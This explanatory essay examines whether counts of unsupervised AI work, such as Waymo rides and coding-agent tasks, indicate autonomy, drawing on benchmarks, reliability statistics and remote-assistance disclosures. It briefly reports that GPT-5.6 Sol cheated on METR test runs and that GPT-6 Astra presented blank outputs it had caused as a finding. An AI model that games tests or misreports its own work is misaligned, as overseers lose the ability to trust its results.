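# Unsupervised deployment volume as a leading indicator of AI autonomy

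## What is being counted, and the terms needed to read it

Unsupervised deployment volume is the number of real tasks an AI system completes in a given period without a human monitoring it while it works. A task might be a taxi ride, a warehouse robot's retrieval of an item from a shelf, or a programming job that a software agent (a program that takes actions on a user's behalf) finishes without stopping for approval. Some observers regard this number as the best sign of how autonomous AI has become, and expect it to rise before AI takes over work more widely. Its reliability as an indicator depends on what was counted, which is seldom clear from a headline figure.

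For example, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in some ten US cities (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). That is about 50 rides a minute. InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* that the weekly total was twice the level of April 2025.

The figure shows that customers paid for half a million trips in a week in cars with no driver at the wheel, which is much more than a film of one trip could show. It doesn't show how often a remote worker helped, how many trips ended early, which roads the company avoided, how far the cars drove with nobody inside, or whether the business made a profit. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the Alphabet division that houses Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million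 in the third quarter of 2026.

The unit may also differ between the two figures. The March figure covers paid rides, while the funding announcement Waymo (2026) published a month earlier reported more than 400,000 "rides provided" a week, which could include free trips for employees.

### Demos, benchmarks and deployment counts

A demo is a performance a developer stages to show that a system can do something. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one called OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in common web and desktop applications. A deployment count is the number of tasks a system did for customers or for its operator's own business.

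| | Who picks the task | Who bears the cost of failure | Who sees the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | The developer | The developer, who can usually try again | Often the developer alone |
| Benchmark | The authors of the test | Almost nobody; the score drops | Anyone, if the tester publishes the results |
| Deployment count | Customers, within limits the operator sets | Customers, bystanders and the operator | The customer and the operator; the public only through complaints, press reports or compulsory filings |

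Deployment has no advantage in the last column. A failed benchmark task lowers a published score, but a failed taxi ride may be left out of a total that includes only completed rides. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. Half a million completed rides could come from 501,000 attempts, a success rate of 99.8%, or from 550,000, a rate of 90.9%.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, warn that a single successful demonstration does not establish how often a system succeeds. Similarly, they write that a product's release shows that people can use it, but not how reliable it is. They also note that in benchmarks of customer-service tasks, a system that sometimes finishes a task can look much less reliable when it has to succeed on every repetition.

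A model's time horizon, a benchmark measure often cited in arguments about autonomy, is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Zhu and Cai accept time horizon as a measure of capability but object to reading more into it, because the test tasks are comparatively clean, many employers need a success rate far above 50%, and the time a person would spend on a task is not the time an agent can safely be left alone.

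### Capability, autonomy and the scales that rank it

Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, while autonomy is the extent to which it works without human involvement in practice. Lassiter and Bent (2026) distinguish the two in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of criteria and metrics, but observe that most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, arguing that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent independently of how capable it is. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a lot if its job is simple and narrow enough. Their example is a program that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of sums without supervision. Such a program would score very high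 on unsupervised deployment volume, so anyone who reads a count as a sign of advancing AI has to ask how hard the tasks were.

People may also give a system less freedom than it could handle, and this gap is called the deployment overhang. A user can instead give a weak model broader permissions than it can handle.

The usual scale of autonomy for cars comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, but works only within set conditions.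 A Level 5 car would work anywhere a human could drive. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel and a limited service area fits Level 4.

The levels describe a feature's design. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. The manufacturer decides what the feature is for and also decides its level, and SAE International states that a level cannot be assigned from observation alone. Level 4 also covers a very wide range. A delivery vehicle confined to a closed campus can qualify, and so can a service like Waymo's. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. A fleet could grow a thousandfold without moving up a level, and deployment counts appeal to people partly because they register that growth.

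Several competing scales measure the autonomy of software agents. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user: an operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off on consequential actions, and an observer can only read the logs and hit an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' internal agents by risk, adopts these five levels.

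The boundaries between levels blur in daily use. Many coding agents have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without asking permission for each step. Turning it on lengthens the typical turn, the stretch of work between two human inputs, but a user who can still interrupt is more than an observer. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything has effectively stopped supervising. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved design problems of their approver level, and it is a reason to define autonomy by what happens in practice.

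They also propose a direct way to measure autonomy. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent misses a chosen success threshold, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. A deployment count has the advantage of measuring real work, but it usually lacks the most useful part of this procedure, a record of the help the agent received.

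### Words for human help

An operating domain is the set of places, conditions and task types in which a system is allowed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Domains can shrink as well as grow. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed freeway driving at the end of July. Ride totals from before and after such a change cover different kinds of driving.

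An intervention is any human act during a task that changes what the system does. The human may be a safety monitor, who sits in the vehicle and can stop it or take over, or a remote worker. In remote assistance, the remote worker answers a query from the system or suggests a path, but does not steer. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant might look through the cameras, see an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, the remote worker directly controls the vehicle's movement, and SAE International does not regard this as automation. SAE avoids the common synonym "teleoperation" in its standard because writers use the word inconsistently, so a company that reports "teleoperated" trips may mean either kind of help.

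Monitoring a system is different from responding to its alerts. In the standard's example, a person who hears a fire alarm was not necessarily watching the alarm. By the same reasoning, a remote assistant who waits for calls from a fleet is not monitoring any particular car, so a ride can count as unsupervised even though someone helped with it. Judging how much the machine did alone also requires the intervention rate.

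Lassiter and Bent give two forms of that rate. One divides the tasks in which a human stepped in by all tasks:

intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Here N is the number of tasks, and h is 1 for a task with an intervention and 0 for a task without. The other form divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps the system took. Published data often allow only a rough version of either calculation. Hubbard found 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles. That gives about 4 stops per 100 rides (161,824 ÷ 4,080,000), or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (161,824 ÷ 33,300,000). The share of rides that needed help may differ from 4%, because one ride can involve several stops and a car can need help with no passenger in it.

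Empty miles, those driven with no passenger aboard, made up 47.9% of Waymo's California driving that quarter. Total miles rose 18% from the previous quarter while rides fell 3%, so an operator could truthfully report growth or decline for the same period, depending on whether it counted miles or rides.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Local governments issue building permits months before builders finish the houses, so an economist who wants to know how many homes will come onto the market next year can watch permits. This makes permits a leading indicator of completions. The number of people working on building sites is a coincident indicator of construction, because it rises and falls at the same time as construction does. Completions are a lagging indicator of construction activity, because they drop long after builders have stopped breaking ground.

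An indicator is leading only relative to a particular outcome. Building permits, for example, come before housing completions but after the developer's decision to build. Some permits also lapse without a house being built, so an economist also wants a track record showing how often, and by how long, a rise in permits preceded a rise in completions.

Waymo's ride count is a coincident indicator of driverless taxi service in Waymo's cities, because the rides are the service. It probably lags behind what the cars can do, since a careful company opens a city to the public only after its own tests there have gone well. The interesting claim is that the count is a leading indicator of something else, such as driverless trucking, robotaxis in many more countries, or a general willingness to let machines work unsupervised.

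In mid-August 2026, California's regulator approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory, a step much like issuing a building permit. The company's next filing listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard reads the larger area more as a statement of intent than as a measure of growth. If rides later fill the area, the approval will have come before the rise in the ride count, which would weaken the case for treating the ride count as the early signal.

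### The claim in three parts

The case for unsupervised deployment volume as a leading indicator bundles together three statements that need different evidence:

1. The work was unsupervised.
2. The volume reflects reliability.
3. The volume moves before wider autonomy does.

Whether anyone supervised the work depends on where people sat, what they could see and whether they could act in time. Even a large ride total can't show this, because each ride counts once whether or not a safety monitor was aboard.

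Volume is plausibly linked to reliability over several years, since an operator that trusts its machines will run more of them. Over shorter periods the link may not hold. In the same California quarter that Waymo's rides fell 3%, its reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters of comparable data. Complaints rose, so not every measure improved, but someone using volume to gauge reliability would have concluded that the cars were getting worse. Ride counts also depend on demand, fleet size and the reach of the service, and an owner with Alphabet's capacity to absorb losses can keep cars on the road before fares cover their cost.

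Timing is the hardest part to establish. A fair test would specify in advance what wider autonomy the count should predict, record when the count began to rise and when the predicted change arrived, and check whether something easier to track, such as benchmark scores or regulators' approvals, had risen earlier. The count could fail this test even if it met the other requirements. For example, Waymo's rides could all be unsupervised and its cars highly reliable, but the total might still predict nothing about a warehouse robot, which handles different objects in a different operating domain.

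## Why a deployment count might say more than a demo or a benchmark

Self-driving cars looked nearly finished long before the public could ride in one. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the delay in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A Carnegie Mellon University truck was driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy on a drive around Palo Alto in which the car made no mistakes, and he thought the technology was very close. Public rides were still years away, and Karpathy told Patel that self-driving is even now "nowhere near done".

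### The march of nines

Karpathy's explanation is that reliability improves in a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and he says each takes the same amount of work. One nine is enough for a demo. On this view, a developer who has reached 90% and needs 99.999% has done a fifth of the work, although less than ten percentage points remain.

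The last few percentage points of reliability matter because errors accumulate over a long job. If a job has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability r, the whole job succeeds with probability rⁿ. A 100-step job therefore succeeds about 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable.

| Success rate per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
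|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability per step allows a job ten times as long at the same overall success rate. A short demo barely reveals the differences between the systems in the table, since even the worst one completes a single step nine times out of ten. The table underestimates systems that can recover from a mistake, as a car does when it misses a turn and finds another route.

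The equal-work rule is an impression from experience. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gone through "maybe three nines or two nines" in those five years, and gave no measure of the work each one took. But the case against demos depends only on the weaker claim that later nines take a lot of work and that a demo can't show whether anyone has done it.

It is less certain whether the lesson from cars applies to other AI systems. Patel objected that mistakes in software usually do less harm than mistakes on the road, and that today's language models already have much of the perception and common sense that car developers had to build. Karpathy replied that an error in production code can expose millions of people's personal data, and doubted that the newer models generalize as well as Patel suggested. But Karpathy agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, so progress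 could be faster there.

Karpathy argued for judging finished products but didn't propose ride counts as the measure. In the same interview, he warned that an empty driver's seat can be misleading because staff may be helping remotely.

### What a decision to stop supervising reveals

A failed demo costs a developer some embarrassment. An operator that takes the human out of a paying service has more to lose, because it must now pay for failures that the human used to prevent. Suppose that supervising one task costs S, that a failure costs the operator C, and that the system fails with probability p when left alone. If a supervisor would have prevented every failure, the operator gains by removing supervision only when

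p × C < S, or equivalently p < S / C

An outsider who can estimate S and C therefore learns something about how reliable the operator believes its system is, without seeing its test data. The dollar amounts below are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Supervision saved per task | Cost of a failure to the operator | The operator must believe failures are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride | $8 | $10 million | 1 in 1.25 million |
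| Code change | $5 | $50 | 1 in 10 |
| Code change that could leak customers' data | $5 | $1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Taxi ride, with the operator bearing a tenth of the harm | $8 | $1 million | 1 in 125,000 |

A million unsupervised taxi rides and a million unsupervised code changes are the same deployment volume, but in these cases the rides imply a belief in reliability 125,000 times stronger. Someone can reasonably let an agent make low-stakes, reversible changes even if they expect one in eleven to fail. A deployment count is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the damage a failure would do.

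The calculation also assumes that the supervisor would catch every failure. If the supervisor would catch only half, supervision is worth half as much, and the ceiling for the ordinary taxi ride rises to 1 in 625,000.

The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. When a failure injures a pedestrian or brings down a customer's website, the operator may not pay the full cost, because of insurance, limited liability or a victim who never sues. The less it pays, the less we can infer about safety from its willingness to run the system unsupervised.

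Subsidies also weaken the inference. An operator may value an unsupervised ride for the data it yields, for market share or for its effect on investors. If those benefits are worth $42 a ride on top of the $8 saved, the operator can accept a failure rate of up to 1 in 200,000 ($50 ÷ $10 million). This is a realistic possibility for Waymo, whose parent can absorb very large losses.

The operator may also be wrong about p, but the error shows up sooner in a large fleet. Suppose the true rate of $10 million failures is 1 in 125,000 rides, ten times the rate that the operator of the ordinary taxi service can afford. At 500,000 rides a week, the number Waymo gave in March 2026, there would be about four such failures every week. A pilot service giving 1,000 rides a week would run for 125 weeks on average before its first. Continued operation at high volume is therefore better evidence than the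 launch of a service, if the operator sees the failures and pays for them.

Even so, half a million rides reflect far fewer separate judgments, because an operator decides to remove the driver for a whole city or software release at once, and passenger demand turns that one decision into many rides.

### How much a trouble-free record proves

Volume also supplies direct statistical evidence. Suppose a system completes n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of so clean a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record:

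(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A hundred flawless demo rides are thus consistent with a failure rate of 3%. The illustrative taxi operator would need 3.75 million rides without such a failure to support its belief in a rate below 1 in 1.25 million. A fleet giving 500,000 rides a week would complete them in seven and a half weeks. The cheap code change would need only about 30 clean trials. The best statistical reason for preferring deployment is that a company cannot stage 3.75 million demos.

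However, a deployment count gives only n. It doesn't show whether there were any failures, and the rule applies only if there were none and the system and its tasks stayed much the same throughout. A new software release or a move onto freeways makes the earlier record less relevant.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used this reasoning for road deaths in 2016. Human driving in the United States produced about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the mileage needed to show that a driverless fleet is no worse was

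3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

with no deaths at all. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

In September 2026 Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June, a total that can be compared with RAND's number. The failure-free version of that number doesn't apply, however, because at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, so some crashes that severe happened, though the announcement doesn't separate deaths from injuries. The fatal crash on record was in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was standing still, but the human death rate and Waymo's comparison both include crashes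 regardless of fault.

With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, because a fleet with 4.74 expected deaths would see one or none only 5% of the time. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would have left an upper limit of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above RAND's human rate.

None of this suggests that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Deaths are so rare that 270 million miles isn't enough to tell, but less severe crashes are common enough to compare sooner. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit, would take about 96 deaths ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)²), or 8.8 billion miles. The national average is also only a rough comparison for Waymo, whose figures come from five metropolitan areas.

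### Benchmarks and repeated success

Benchmarks can measure reliability, but a headline score is usually how often a model succeeds on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much unreliability such a score hides. Its test has 544 short questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, for example with the names changed or the picture rearranged. In typical questions, a model must count the mugs without steam in an image or list the colors of letters in a neon sign.

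The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times, without tools. From those runs they calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in all.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
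| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the one-try score and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Someone choosing a model for work that nobody will check would learn much more from the stricter measure.

The arithmetic of the march of nines assumes that attempts are independent, and these results show that they aren't always. If they were, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time. Its failures are concentrated in certain questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, while it gets others right nearly every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure to questions a model always missed and half to answers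 that varied between runs. A system that fails predictably is easier to deploy, because its operator can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

The test exaggerates how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model in the development panel got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the human volunteers answered the original questions only once each, not 16 times. Working without calculators or other aids, they got 90.8% right, which was lower than the best models' scores.

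Kelly and colleagues cite work by Rabanser and others, who found that AI agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. If so, ordinary benchmark scores would make agents look ready for unsupervised work before they are.

Work can also fail in ways that a short question with one right answer doesn't test. The research group Epoch AI built an evaluation from jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools, and graders judged the output against the standard for a human employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round, in October 2026, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

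Despite the 65% score, Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person reviewing the work could catch this mistake, but a count of finished experiments would include it as a success.

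Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined benchmark index. The tasks and standards come from one employer, and a less demanding one might already accept some of the output. But the gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is hard to dismiss.

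Both studies show that scoring only one try, or only what a computer can grade, leaves out much of what an employer needs to know before it stops checking an AI's work. But the studies are also tests that researchers set and graded, so they are a poor reason to abandon tests.

### What benchmarks do better

A benchmark uses the same tasks as the models change. The Remote Labor Index, for example, collects real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Later results were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

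Some of that rise may come from the better software the testers built around the newer models. Even so, the testers gave every agent the same kind of project and held it to the same standard. A deployment count rarely allows that kind of comparison. If one company's agents finish twice as many jobs as another's, the first company may have better agents, more customers or easier jobs.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

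An evaluator can also benchmark a model before there are any deployments to count, while its developer is still deciding whether to release it. This early warning matters for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, because evidence from deployment would come only after harm had occurred.

Sometimes a good test result leads directly to deployment. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate this work. Here, anyone watching the test would have anticipated the change before it appeared in a count of automated charts.

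### The time horizon

The benchmark measure closest to autonomy is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed.

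The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's probability of success, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P(t) is one half. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h ÷ 4^(1/b) and 99% of the time on tasks of length h ÷ 99^(1/b). With an illustrative value of b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes.

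Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's guide, describes the 80% horizon as the more useful one for deciding how much work to leave unreviewed. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By the rule of three, just showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend.

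METR also warns that its time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, is not the time an agent can work alone. Agents often finish much faster than people do. The people whose times METR uses are also more like new hires than experienced employees who know the project.

A model can be reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it did reliably could leave it to do those unsupervised, and would build up a large deployment count despite the model's 50% benchmark success rate at that task length.

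The latest values are very uncertain. Metavert, reading METR's data on October 6, 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The last update logged on METR's page by then was from May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

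METR separately published a more recent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The larger number is far outside the range METR trusts. A deployment count has the same weakness wherever an agent can mark its own job as finished, and reviewers seldom check those jobs for cheating as METR's reviewers check its test runs.

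Choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the limit of the test. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. New tasks would help, but work that takes a person more than 16 hours is rarely self-contained enough for such a test. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum discussion of the problem, suggests that the time horizon may stop being worth maintaining in its original form. It mentions observational data as one possible replacement, which could include records of how people use AI in their work.

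## How to tell whether the work was unsupervised

A deployment count is evidence of autonomy only if we know where the people involved were while the machine worked. With a robotaxi, they may be in the car, in a car behind it, in an office thousands of miles away or in a tow truck. The table is ordered from the most human involvement to the least.

| Form of involvement | What the person can do during the task | What would reveal it |
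|---|---|---|
| Driver at the wheel | Drive, or supervise and take over at once | A look through the window; the type of permit |
| Safety monitor | Stop the car or take over, often from the passenger seat | Riders' photos and videos; the type of permit |
| Following car | Watch from behind, call for a stop, recover the car | Footage of the same car behind on several trips; staff rosters |
| Remote driving | Control the car's movement from a distance | The control software and its speed limit; session logs |
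| Continuous remote watching | See live video and step in without being asked | Vehicles per worker; job descriptions; logs of who opened which video feed |
| Remote assistance on request | Answer a question or suggest a path | Request logs; filings about stopped cars; accident investigations |
| Field staff | Free, restart, tow or drive away a stuck car | Dispatch and towing records; job listings |
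| Review afterwards | Nothing, because the task is over | Audit records |

Human supervisors are easiest to identify when they are in or near the car. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes separate permits for "drivered" service, with a safety driver in the vehicle, and for driverless service. In California, then, you can mostly tell whether a ride was supervised from the permit it ran under.

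In other cases it can be harder to tell whether anyone was supervising. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), describes Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, at the end of 2025. An employee rode in the front passenger seat and sometimes had to move to the driver's seat. In mid-December there were confusing reports of Teslas driving around Austin with no monitor, while paying customers still had one. A video of an empty Tesla from that month is evidence about that car, but it doesn't show whether the cars carrying paying customers had a monitor.

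Outsiders cannot observe a company's remote operations center, so the evidence has to come from the company's statements, its logs and the findings of incident investigations.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven US developers of self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one of his 14 questions, he asked how often remote staff are called on, per mile or per trip, and how often their input changes the vehicle's plan. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the replies on March 31 with a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the companies gave a frequency.

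Their reasons differed. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the numbers aren't comparable because its rate changes quickly and companies define a session differently. Nuro cited security and trade secrets. Tesla didn't answer the question and ended its letter with a general appeal to confidentiality. Waymo said that it tracks requests by city and time of day but that publishing the data would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It added that the raw number isn't "material", because the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

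May Mobility has a point about definitions, because one "session" can mean quite different things. A Waymo may send a question while its confidence is still high enough to continue, whereas a Motional car typically stops first. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a human changed the plan, which would avoid much of this problem. According to the letters, Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software, May Mobility puts every suggestion in the vehicle's log, and Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection each week. The companies could therefore calculate the number they are withholding, though withholding it doesn't show that it is high.

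Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that the cars got better at going around such obstacles. It doesn't show that they need less help overall, because one category's share can fall while the total number of interactions stays the same or grows.

The letters give more detail about remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take direct control of a car if it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo said that it doesn't use remote driving and had never used the tool outside training, but the tool comes close to remote driving. The other five companies said that their staff cannot drive the vehicles.

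The companies also differ on whether anyone watches the cars, a difference that is not clear from the phrase "remote assistance". Waymo says its agents do not monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and instead wait in a pool for the next request. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox writes that its team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", though its workers step in only when a car sends a request.

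Markey also asked about latency, the delay in sending information between vehicle and worker. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way, and Nuro 200. Waymo's median was 150 for its US centers and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to get back. Zoox's worst case was 333 milliseconds, and May Mobility's was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

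Tesla's omission matters most, because Tesla is the company that permits remote driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 miles an hour covers 4.4 feet in that time. No study or federal standard sets a similar limit for remote advice, where network delay is a small part of the wait. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time an agent needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds". Latency therefore helps a reader judge whether remote driving would be safe, but is almost no use for judging how much help the cars get.

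Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a case from January 2026 casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

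At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

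Waymo describes its agents' role as "advice, not control", which is accurate here because the agent didn't steer or brake. Yet the agent determined what the car did with a one-word answer. The car's first action was right and the human made the outcome worse. Human help can therefore worsen a car's record as well as improve it, but either way the record partly reflects human decisions.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so an explanation based on overseas staff is unlikely, but an outdated picture remains possible. The NTSB has not determined a cause. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The Austin school district has also reported other Waymos passing its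 buses, but nothing published so far shows that an agent was involved in each case.

Ride totals don't include this event because the car had no passenger. The public knows about the agent's answer because federal investigators looked into the case. Similarly, the NTSB disclosed that after a Waymo struck and slightly injured a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

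### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo withheld its request rate, but it did publish staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026. The fleet then had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. From these figures:

3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent
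70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week
400,000 rides ÷ 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 34 rides per agent-hour
3,600 seconds ÷ 34 rides ≈ 106 seconds of agent time per ride

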